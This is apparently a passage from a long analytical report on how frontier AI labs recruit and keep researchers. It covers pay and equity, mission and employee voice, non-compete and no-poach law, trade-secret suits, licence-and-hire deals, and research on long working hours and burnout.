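Departures make the remaining stakes less attractive. If one founder's exit cuts the chance of success to 15%, the average value of a 1% stake falls to $75 million, and an $80 million offer now beats it even for someone who doesn't mind the risk. If that person leaves too, the chance falls again. A rival that recruits two or three founders may therefore get others for less. Investors also dislike seeing founders leave, and the former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman guessed that OpenAI had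 seen a chance to damage Murati's fundraising.

Thinking Machines had also released only one product by January 2026, a tool called Tinker for adapting open models, and some staff had been frustrated about its direction. The same source said the company had since resolved this. Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion and also lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Both companies lost people despite having famous leaders and far more money than most start-ups, though two cases don't prove that young labs can't keep their staff.

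Rich employers may not keep researchers for long either. Within a year of leaving Thinking Machines, Zoph and Metz had both left OpenAI, and Tulloch was leaving Meta. A large offer can persuade a researcher to move, but other employers will probably make that researcher large offers too.

### Computing power and autonomy

Researchers also choose labs for the experiments they can run there. Zuckerberg told The Information in 2025 that the people he was recruiting wanted as few subordinates and as many chips as possible. He had an obvious reason to present Meta's offer as more than money, but Axios also lists computing power, influence over what gets built and technical freedom among the things top researchers care about.

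A start-up can sometimes offer more computing power per person than a large lab. If it spends $500 million a year on chips for 50 researchers, each gets $10 million worth. A large lab that spends $10 billion on research computing for 2,000 people provides $5 million each. But the start-up can't run a billion-dollar experiment, and chipmakers usually serve their largest customers first. The start-up may suit someone with many ideas to test in small experiments better than someone who wants to test one at the largest scale.

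In June 2025 the investor Deedy Das wrote that Meta was offering AI researchers over $2 million a year and still losing them to OpenAI and Anthropic. He had heard of about three cases that week. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* also cites SignalFire, which attributes Anthropic's success to giving researchers autonomy, letting them work flexibly and not pushing them into management to get ahead.

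This is weak evidence that autonomy matters more than money. Das works at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and three cases could easily be exceptional. The people who left Meta may also have earned more at their new employers. Anthropic's shares have risen so much since mid-2025 that even someone who cared only about money should have turned down $2 million a year from Meta to join Anthropic.

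### Mission

Amodei said in 2025 that Meta was trying to buy agreement with a company's mission, which money couldn't buy. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its direction, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Staff who believe in that purpose would lose something by moving to Meta, whatever it paid.

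A modest salary can help a lab find people who believe in its mission. If Anthropic paid much less than its rivals, anyone who joined would presumably want something other than money. But as its shares soared, joining stopped being a financial sacrifice, so it no longer distinguished believers from people who expected to get rich. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that by August 2026 Amodei was worried about recruits who came for money rather than the mission.

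Anthropic has tried to identify them in interviews. It reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate said on an anonymous website that they had admitted they would not be happy. Anthropic probably learns little from the question, since candidates can easily give the answer it wants. Some applicants spend more than $4,000 on coaching for its interviews, according to Fore.

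A fall in the share price would be a better test. If staff stayed after losing most of their paper wealth while rivals still offered large packages, mission would be the most likely explanation. Anthropic's value has risen almost continuously since 2023, so nobody has been able to see this happen yet.

### Disagreement over a lab's conduct

A lab that attracts people with a mission can lose them by appearing to abandon it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, or they can complain and try to change it. Complaints carry more weight when the people making them could easily leave, so scarce researchers have unusual influence.

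OpenAI's staff used that influence in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. The board reinstated him within five days. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis had put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some may also have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. The threat worked because so many people made it together and another employer was ready to hire them.

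Researchers campaigned on many more subjects in 2026. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition for an international effort to slow automated AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff said they had helped persuade OpenAI to support regulation, including an auditing bill in California. The company said that what it was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its positions. Growing public concern about AI may also have influenced them.

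Employers still set limits. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. But researchers disagree about safety and regulation, so a policy that keeps one may drive out another.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed his criticisms but stayed. They may have stayed because they thought they could change more from inside, because they had unvested shares, or because they thought other labs were worse.

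Anthropic has also given employees other than its founders a formal say. Its filing created a special class of shares for them that carries no right to profits but allows a vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Having a vote may persuade some employees to argue rather than resign, but the listing has made many employees rich enough to resign over a disagreement without worrying about money.

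## Can contracts and promises not to recruit keep researchers in place?

A lab that can't persuade a researcher to stay may try to restrict where that person works next, or who can make them an offer. California, where most American frontier labs are based, allows much less of this than Britain or China.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a time. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has voided them even if the employee signed in another state. So OpenAI can't stop a researcher in San Francisco from resigning and starting at Anthropic the next day.

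Most other American states enforce noncompete clauses that their courts consider reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a Texas court blocked it that August. Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement* reports that the commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeal in September 2025. It withdrew the rule in February 2026, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and now pursues individual employers instead. A bill introduced in Congress that October would help only lower-paid workers. EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026) reports a cut-off of $100,000 a year, far below what a frontier researcher earns.

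British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Many employers also use garden leave, in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll but does no work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some researchers in Britain from joining competitors for six months, and some senior ones for a year, while still paying them. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and worked at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff kept asking him how to escape, and urged others not to sign such contracts. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively. In November 2025 the British government published a paper on reforming non-competes, whose options included a time limit and a complete ban.

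Paying a departing researcher to wait before joining a rival can be a bargain for the employer. Suppose the researcher knows methods that would be worth $100 million to the rival today but lose half their value every six months as other labs catch up. After a year, they are worth $25 million. The old lab has denied its rival $75 million of benefit by paying one year's salary.

Chinese law sets firmer limits. Under the Labour Contract Law, employers can impose non-competes only on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, for at most two years. Employers must also pay compensation every month. If the contract gives no amount, courts generally award 30% of the employee's average pay over the previous year.

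Whether a clause keeps someone from leaving depends on its length and on who pays for the wait. Let *w* be the researcher's present yearly pay, *v* the rival's offer, *T* the wait in years and *c* the share of present pay that the old employer provides during it. Leaving pays better than staying if the researcher expects to keep working in the field for more than

n = T(v − cw)/(v − w)

years, counted from the day of resignation. The table assumes that the researcher earns $2 million and the rival offers $3 million.

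| Wait | Pay during the wait | Years before leaving pays off |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | At once |
| One year | Full | 1 |
| One year | 30% | 2.4 |
| One year | None | 3 |
| Two years | 30% | 4.8 |

A year's wait at full pay delays a move but hardly discourages it. Two years at 30% pay would stop anyone who expects AI to take over their work within four years, unless the rival makes up the lost pay. Doing so would cost the rival $2.8 million in this example, a small sum for a lab that badly wants a particular person. The researcher may worry more about becoming much less useful after two years away from frontier models.

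Most of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so its waiting periods did not stop all moves to rivals. Some of those who left probably worked in California, and nobody has published how many had signed a non-compete, so the clauses may still have kept others from leaving.

### The Michigan study

Comparing people who signed non-competes with people who didn't doesn't reliably show what the clauses do, because employers choose whom to ask. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, uses a change in Michigan law instead. Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed a new competition law that repealed the ban, apparently without anyone noticing, and employers could then enforce them. Because the change seems to have been an accident,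 it was probably not a response to how often inventors were changing jobs.

Marx and colleagues used patents to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared the change in job moves in Michigan, which had begun enforcing non-compete agreements, with the change in states that still refused to enforce them, and allowed for the unusual importance of the car industry in Michigan. Enforcement reduced inventors' mobility by about 8%. The effect was stronger for inventors with company-specific skills and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field.

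An 8% reduction is modest. A lab that loses 12 of every 100 researchers each year would keep about one more. The effect could be larger for frontier researchers because they are highly specialised, but they also attract offers big enough to cover a long wait. Patents also give only a rough record of job changes, since an inventor who moves and never patents again disappears from the data.

*Regional disadvantage?* (2015), a later study by Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming, found that Michigan's new restrictions drove some inventors to states that did not enforce non-competes, and that those who left tended to be more productive. A country that made its AI researchers wait two years between jobs might lose some of its best to California.

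### DeepSeek's condition for investors

Liang Wenfeng tried to restrict the recruiters instead. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026) reports that his most important requirement for the companies and funds investing in DeepSeek's first outside round was that they not poach its people or encourage them to start their own businesses. The Low Down's summary of the article adds that investors also could not let other AI companies they owned shares in recruit from DeepSeek. Liang told the investors' meeting that DeepSeek would help other companies, even ones that build large models, on the same condition.

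All these reports rely on one article, written for the Chinese media account Elsewhere, that does not quote any contract. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) describes the condition as a commitment but says that the report is unverified and that neither DeepSeek nor Tencent had commented. The condition could be a binding clause or just something Liang asked for. Either would fit the importance he gave to a stable team.

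Even an informal promise not to recruit could restrain Tencent, which had hired AI researchers from ByteDance and OpenAI. Tencent was DeepSeek's largest outside investor, with about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), according to Sacra. Investors also agreed to hold their shares for five years in a partnership that Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, manages. Tencent therefore has little reason to anger him over one researcher, especially if it hopes to join later rounds.

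The promise doesn't bind companies that did not invest. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek's V3 model, went to Xiaomi in late 2025, and Xiaomi is not among the investors that Sacra names. Funds may also be unable to keep the promise, because a minority shareholder usually can't tell a company whom to hire. The venture firm Monolith, for example, backs both DeepSeek and the company behind Kimi, a rival model.

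### The Silicon Valley agreements of 2005–2009

American technology companies once made similar promises to each other in secret. In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued six of them over agreements not to "cold call" one another's employees. Apple had agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google also had them with Intel and Intuit. Engineers could still apply to the other company, but most people with a good job hear about a better one only when a recruiter contacts them. The companies settled at once and promised to stop, without admitting that they had broken the law.

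About 64,000 employees then brought a class action against these companies and Lucasfilm. The companies paid a total of $435 million, or about $6,800 per employee before lawyers' fees. In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021), the economist Matthew Gibson compared salaries at the companies involved with those at other employers, before and after the government's investigation. He estimated that the agreements had cut salaries by 5.6%. For someone earning $150,000, that is a loss of $8,400 a year, which is more than the settlement paid per employee.

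American law treats a bare promise between competitors not to recruit as illegal in itself, like price-fixing. If the promise is "ancillary", meaning that it supports a legitimate project and is reasonably necessary to it, a court instead weighs its benefits against its harm. DeepSeek's condition could qualify, because an investor may learn which researchers matter most, and the investment would be worth less to DeepSeek if the investor used that knowledge to hire them. The reported promise also binds only the investor, whereas Apple and Google each agreed not to recruit the other's staff.

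That defence weakens as the promise covers more. A fund that employs no AI researchers gives up little, but Tencent competes with DeepSeek for staff. A ban on helping people found companies, or one that extends to every company in a fund's portfolio, goes well beyond protecting what an investor learns in a meeting. China's competition law, which would apply here, does not specifically mention agreements about hiring, so a Chinese court's decision is hard to predict.

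A company can be fined for agreeing not to recruit another company's staff even if it owns shares in that company. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018, and the shareholders' agreement contained limited clauses against hiring certain employees. The two companies soon widened these into a general agreement not to approach each other's staff. The fine also covered dividing up national markets and sharing sensitive information.

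### Trade-secret suits

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. An employer can sue a former employee who takes such information, or a rival that knowingly uses it. But American federal law does not let a judge bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects OpenAI to argue in its dispute with Apple that some of the alleged secrets are employees' general expertise.

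On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and the engineer Chang Liu. Apple accuses Liu of keeping a work laptop and downloading dozens of confidential files after he left, and Tan of asking candidates to bring Apple components to job interviews (Shultz, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*). OpenAI and both men deny wrongdoing.

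OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees is lawful in itself. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that California lets employees leave for a competitor, but that OpenAI would have a problem if people took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them. He also thinks coaching Apple's staff on how to leave is legal and may even be good business practice, according to Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*.

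Apple has won some early protection. The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an order against OpenAI, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held it. The court approved this agreement on 16 October, but the agreement does not decide whether anyone took secrets, as The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes. Later that month the judge ordered OpenAI to disclose more about how it recruits.

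OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It said that Apple's practices "trap" employees by encouraging them to keep work on personal accounts, which Apple can then search for evidence against people who leave (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). OpenAI also accused an engineer who spent six months there of taking confidential files back to Apple. *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) quotes reports that Apple had looked for OpenAI's information in October and found none. The case, which is still open, concerns hardware, but its outcome will affect how carefully frontier labs question the people they recruit from each other.

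xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did worse. It sued OpenAI in September 2025 over employees who had moved there, and later concentrated on a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning: employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that alone doesn't imply that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal secrets.

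xAI's separate suit against Li was still pending in June, and he denies wrongdoing. That suit had more effect on where he could work. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor while xAI checked that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI says he never worked there. So a suit over documents can sometimes do the work of a non-compete, even in California, if there is evidence that the employee copied something.

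The threat of a lawsuit may matter more than its outcome. In *More stars stay, but the brightest ones still leave* (2015), Martin Ganco, Rosemarie Ziedonis and Rajshree Agarwal found that inventors in the American semiconductor industry were less likely to join a competitor if their employer had a record of suing over patents, although this deterred the best inventors least. A junior engineer may stay to avoid a suit, but a researcher with a $50 million offer can expect the new employer to pay the lawyers.

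### Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff

A large company can also hire a whole team at once by paying the team's employer to release them. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. He and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion for a deal that included a licence to the start-up's technology, and both founders returned to Google with about 30 colleagues. Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors and continued with its remaining staff, but stopped building its own large models.

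Google licensed technology from Shazeer's start-up instead of buying the company. American law requires companies to notify regulators before large acquisitions of shares or assets, but a licence generally doesn't count as an acquisition if the seller can still license the technology to others. Google could therefore have Shazeer at work within weeks, and it didn't take on the start-up's other obligations.

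Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Google had kept him for about 22 months. If half the price was for him, Google paid more than $60 million a month, on top of his salary.

That could still have been worth it, since $2.7 billion is only about 3% of Alphabet's 2025 spending on data centres and other capital projects. Google also kept the licence and whatever Shazeer had taught his colleagues. But the deal was an extremely expensive way to keep him, and it did not last.

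The structure of the deal may even have made it easier for Shazeer to leave. California does enforce a non-compete when an owner sells a business, because the seller could otherwise immediately use the customers and knowledge the buyer had paid for to compete with the buyer. Google could have asked the founders for a non-compete if it had bought Character.AI outright, but with only a licence it would have had a much weaker claim to this exception.

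Regulators have tried to treat these deals as mergers. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority ruled that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection AI, under which it hired most of the start-up's staff and licensed its technology, counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The FTC asked Amazon about a similar deal with the start-up Adept. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had designed the Character.AI deal to avoid a merger review. Regulators lack a good remedy once such a deal is complete, because they can cancel a licence but can't make researchers return to their old company.

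### Who pays for stability?

Labs have a fair argument for restricting moves, because they have less reason to train junior researchers if rivals can hire them away. Evan Starr found some support for this in *Consider This* (2019). American workers in states with average enforcement of non-competes received about 14% more training, but earned less, than workers in states with no enforcement.

Non-competes hurt researchers most clearly by lowering their pay. Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that the ban increased mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Such restrictions reduce a lab's need to keep people with more money, better projects or shares that vest later, so researchers bear much of the cost of keeping the team together. A researcher who objects to a lab's safety practices also finds it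 harder to resign if doing so means two years out of the field.

Non-competes seem to be worse for research as a whole than the extra training would suggest. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei examined every change in how American states enforced non-competes between 1991 and 2014. A typical increase in enforcement led to 16 to 19% fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the following ten years. Listed companies invested more when their staff could not easily leave, but even they produced less innovation overall.

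Patents are a poor measure of AI research because labs often keep their work secret. Some people would also be glad if frontier AI developed more slowly, and a leading lab might accept slower progress for the field if it got a longer lead. But even leading labs rely on being able to hire from other labs. Anthropic could not have hired from its rivals nearly as quickly if each recruit had first had to wait a year.

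## Do long working hours help or harm a research lab?

A lab that can't hire enough researchers can ask the ones it has to work longer. If 50 people work 72 hours a week instead of 48, they work as many hours as 75 people on the old schedule. The lab won't necessarily get as much research, because tired people slow down and make mistakes, and some may leave.

### The 996 schedule

Chinese technology workers call a 72-hour week "996" because it runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on six days. The schedule became prominent about ten years ago. Companies including Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com relied on it (Royle, 2026). Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, called it a blessing in 2019. Many programmers disagreed and started a campaign that year against companies including Alibaba, JD.com, Pinduoduo and ByteDance (White, 2021). Several work-related deaths intensified the argument (Caixin Global, 2021).

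On 26 August 2021, China's Supreme People's Court and its labour ministry published ten overtime disputes. Employees had won all ten, China Briefing's *"996" is Ruled Illegal* notes. In one, a parcel company had dismissed a worker for refusing to work 996. It had to pay him about a month's wages, which Quartz reports as 8,000 yuan ($1,233).

The 996 schedule was already illegal in China before 2021, though people often say it was outlawed that year. Chinese law limits overtime to 36 hours a month. Someone on 996 who takes two hours of breaks a day still works 60 hours a week, or about 87 hours of overtime a month. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) explains that lower courts must consult typical cases but needn't follow them, and suggests they were unlikely to end overwork.

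Since then, 996 has continued but lost most of its public defenders, according to a BBC article reposted in *AI Firms Demand "996" Employee Effort But Declining Productivity, Quality Follow* (Low, 2026). In 2024 Qu Jing, head of public relations at the search company Baidu, posted videos defending hard work and dismissing concern for employees' wellbeing, and she lost her job because of the outcry. In early 2025 the drone maker DJI and the appliance maker Midea began sending staff home at fixed times.

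Some American AI companies were starting to advertise similar hours. US federal law doesn't limit hours for workers aged 16 and over, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*. The BBC's *The tech firms embracing a 72-hour working week* (2026) describes adverts from Rilla, a New York company whose AI monitors salespeople, that tell people not to join unless they are excited to work about 70 hours a week in person. One of Rilla's managers said that nearly all of its 80 staff worked 996, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reports that another start-up, Sonatic, asked for seven days a week on site and offered free housing and a subscription to a dating service. Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming normal at AI start-ups. By October 2026, bosses were openly telling job seekers about such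 demands, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley job that demands three years of 24/7 hustle* (2026).

These start-ups are a poor guide to frontier labs. Rilla and Sonatic don't train frontier models, and a company that advertises a 70-hour week mostly attracts people willing to work one.

### Hours at frontier labs

Outsiders know about hours at the labs mainly from interviews. The broadest account is a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks*. TechSpot summarises BBC interviews from August 2026 with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and Futurism cites people who spoke to Wired in 2025.

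| Lab | Reported hours a week | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Several large labs | 80 to 100, regularly, for top researchers and executives | Employees and executives, to the Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI | Often up to 80 | Insiders, to Wired |
| OpenAI | At least 70 in most weeks | One former technical employee, to the BBC |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | More than 90 in "sprints" before a release, which can last weeks | Some employees, to the BBC |
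| Google (Gemini staff) | 60, as a recommendation | Co-founder Sergey Brin |
| Meta (AI teams) | Late nights and weekends, with no figure | Employees, to the BBC |
| DeepSeek | Generally no overtime | Founder Liang Wenfeng |

None of these figures comes from time records or a representative survey. People who feel overworked have more reason to talk to a reporter, and people who work long hours tend to overestimate them. In studies comparing Americans' estimates with their time diaries, people who claimed to work more than 75 hours a week typically overestimated by about 25 hours. The Wall Street Journal also found that the longest hours were concentrated in small teams improving the main models or building them into products. Members of these teams often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home.

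The only outside measure of working hours is indirect. Ramp, which handles corporate card payments, recorded a surge in Saturday takeaway orders in San Francisco in 2025, well above earlier years and other cities. More people there were probably working on Saturdays, but the orders don't show who they were or how long they worked.

### The case for long hours

Labs release models within weeks of one another, and a lab that finishes a month late may never have the best model. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Journal that people know they are competing against time and don't want to leave good ideas unexplored. This is a good reason for a single lab to work longer, but a weaker one for the industry as a whole, because no lab gains on the others if they all move from 50 hours a week to 70.

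Idle computing power is expensive too. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on research compute pays about $1.1 million an hour, day and night. If a fault stops a quarter of its chips at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody fixes it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the lab wastes about $18 million.

But a lab can avoid that waste without keeping everyone at work. Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and software handled all but three, which needed much manual work. Labs also appoint "captains" who take turns watching a model's output. When an ordinary experiment ends overnight, another can start if one is already waiting, as seems usual at OpenAI. The cost of idle chips is therefore a better reason to have someone on call than to have the whole team work 72 hours a week.

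Scarcity is a better argument for long hours. Two people working 40 hours a week can't replace one person working 80 if only that person understands the training code. A lab could train a second expert, but that would take some of the first one's time just when a release is due. Before a launch, asking the expert to stay late may be the least disruptive option.

Many researchers also say they choose the pace. Josh Batson of Anthropic told the Journal that he and his colleagues were trying to understand models faster than the models were changing, and that the company's concern for safety drove him. Someone who expects AI to take over research within a few years may sensibly decide to work hard now and rest later. Many researchers hold shares, which give them another incentive to work long hours.

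Not everyone has that choice. Employees at Meta told the BBC that the company "drafted" people onto AI teams, and one said the only way to refuse was to quit. The former OpenAI employee described harsh performance reviews and sudden dismissals. Tamara Myles, who writes about workplace culture, says some people accept 996 because their visa depends on the job.

Even well-paid professionals can work longer than they would like. In *Rat Race Redux* (1996), Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor surveyed young lawyers at two large American firms. Most would have given up a pay rise for shorter hours. But the firms treated long hours as a sign of commitment when choosing partners, so anyone who cut back alone risked looking less committed. AI researchers could be in the same position if their managers judge them partly by how late they work.

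### What munitions workers produced

The best-known evidence on long hours comes from British arms factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records that the physiologist Horace Vernon had collected at a large factory in the Midlands around 1916. The records covered about 100 women turning fuse parts, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men doing heavy work and 15 teenage boys. The four groups provided 122 weekly observations in total, with average hours ranging from 24 to 72.5. The factory's pay sheets recorded output, and the workers didn't know anyone would study it.

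Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A simple curve with the same two thresholds is

Q = H − (H − 49)²/28, for *H* of 49 or more

where *H* is hours worked and *Q* is the number of hours that a rested worker would need to produce the same amount.

| Hours worked | Output, in hours of a rested worker | Gain over a 48-hour week |
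|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | – |
| 56 | 54.3 | 13% |
| 60 | 55.7 | 16% |
| 63 | 56 | 17% |
| 70 | 54.3 | 13% |

On this curve, a 996 week with two hours of breaks a day, or 60 hours of work, yields 16% more output than a 48-hour week for 25% more time. The drop after 63 hours is less certain, because few weeks in the data were that long. Pencavel's more cautious reading is that hours beyond 60 made little difference to output. His data don't cover the weeks of 80 to 100 hours reported at AI labs.

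Weeks that included Sunday work also produced about 10% less than weeks with the same total hours and Sunday off. People who worked eight hours a day for six days produced slightly more than people who worked ten hours a day for seven. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), a later paper on munitions workers, argues that a long week also harms later performance when workers don't have time to recover. A lab may therefore lose some of what it gains in a sprint over the following weeks.

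Factory output is an imperfect guide to research. A machine operator repeats one task and every finished part counts equally, while a researcher may spend a week waiting for results and then have one idea worth more than the rest of the year's work. Research is also more varied, which may make it less tiring, and people can think about a research problem while walking home. But fatigue could do more damage in a job that depends on judgement. The munitions figures may understate the harm from fatigue even in factory work, because workers who fell ill dropped out of the data.

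The study also can't show whether long hours made people quit, because until October 1917 munitions workers needed their employer's permission to move to another munitions firm. The rule was meant to stop companies bidding for scarce labour. But Pencavel cites a survey of American arms producers in the Second World War that associated schedules of 60 hours or more with higher absence, accidents and turnover.

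### Judgement and fatigue

Knowledge work is closer to research, but few studies of it measure output at such long hours. Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann followed call-centre agents in the Netherlands for *Working hours and productivity* (2017) and found that a 10% increase in hours raised output by about 9%. Most of the agents worked part time, so the result is weak evidence about 80-hour weeks.

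For *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (2015), Erin Reid interviewed staff at an American consulting firm that expected very long hours. Some men quietly worked less and let their bosses believe otherwise. Their performance ratings were about as good as those of men who worked the expected hours. Either the extra hours achieved little or the bosses couldn't tell what they achieved, and managers at an AI lab might have just as much trouble telling.

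Hospitals have run the best experiments on tired people making difficult decisions. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004) found that trainee doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts and almost 20 fewer hours a week. However, Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) ran a trial at 117 American surgical training programmes and found that relaxing limits on shift length did not lead to more deaths or serious complications. Shorter shifts mean more handovers between doctors, and information can get lost in a handover. Both groups in the trial also had to average no more than 80 hours a week, so it doesn't show that longer weeks are safe.

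People are poor judges of their own tiredness. In a 2003 laboratory experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers slept six hours a night for two weeks. By the end, they felt only slightly sleepy but did about as badly on tests of attention as people who had missed a whole night's sleep. A researcher who feels fine after weeks of late nights could therefore be more impaired than they realize.

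The effect of fatigue on an AI lab's output depends on whether chips or researchers limit how many experiments it can run. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month. Its researchers can prepare 120 by working 50 hours a week or 140 by working 70, but only 100 can run either way. If tiredness raises the share of experiments with a serious flaw from 10% to 15%, the longer week cuts the number of sound experiments from 90 to 85. If each experiment costs $1 million, the lab also wastes an extra $5 million a month. If the lab had enough chips to run every experiment its researchers prepared, the longer week would raise the number of sound experiments from 108 to 119, even with the higher flaw rate.

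AI agents could reduce the need for late nights by monitoring training runs while staff sleep. Aparna Chennapragada, a Microsoft executive, told the Journal that AI should work around the clock, not her staff. So far, AI tools may be having the opposite effect. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed staff at an American technology company for eight months. Those who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later into the day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, reports that the tools raised both productivity and the risk of burnout. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* warns that such gains can give way to poorer work and higher turnover, but this is a prediction, not a count of resignations.

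### Burnout and quitting

Psychologists usually describe burnout as exhaustion, detachment from the job and a sense of achieving little. In *Born to burnout* (2010), Brian Swider and Ryan Zimmerman combined many earlier studies and found that these three signs together had a correlation of 0.33 with leaving a job. Burnout therefore accounts for about 11% of the variation in who leaves, so it is a warning sign but a weak predictor of whether any one person will leave.

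A 2007 meta-analysis of 183 samples of workers, by Nathan Podsakoff, Jeffery LePine and Marcie LePine, found that quitting was more common among workers who faced obstacles such as office politics and unclear roles. It was slightly less common among those who faced demands they saw as a chance to achieve something, including heavy workloads and tight deadlines, even though earlier work by the same researchers had linked both kinds of stress to strain. The same 70-hour week might therefore help retain a team working on a promising model but drive people away from one that managers keep changing.

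A few people have left AI labs and given burnout as the reason. Hieu Pham, who had worked at xAI, left OpenAI in February 2026 and wrote that he was burnt out, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Due To "Scary" And "Dangerous" Mental Health Toll* reports that he had been there for just over seven months. Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that his sleep and health had improved since. His overwork came from repairing other systems after Google moved computing resources to its AI projects, rather than from building AI.

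Other departures involved illness but are not evidence that long hours caused it. The Next Web groups Lilian Weng's exit from Thinking Machines with those of Fidji Simo, who stepped back from a senior OpenAI post after a flare-up of a chronic illness, and Greg Yang, an xAI co-founder with Lyme disease. Lyme disease comes from tick bites, not overwork, though long hours may make it harder to recover.

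The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying of heart disease than those who work 35 to 40. Most AI researchers are young enough that both risks are small, so these illnesses probably cause few departures in any one year.

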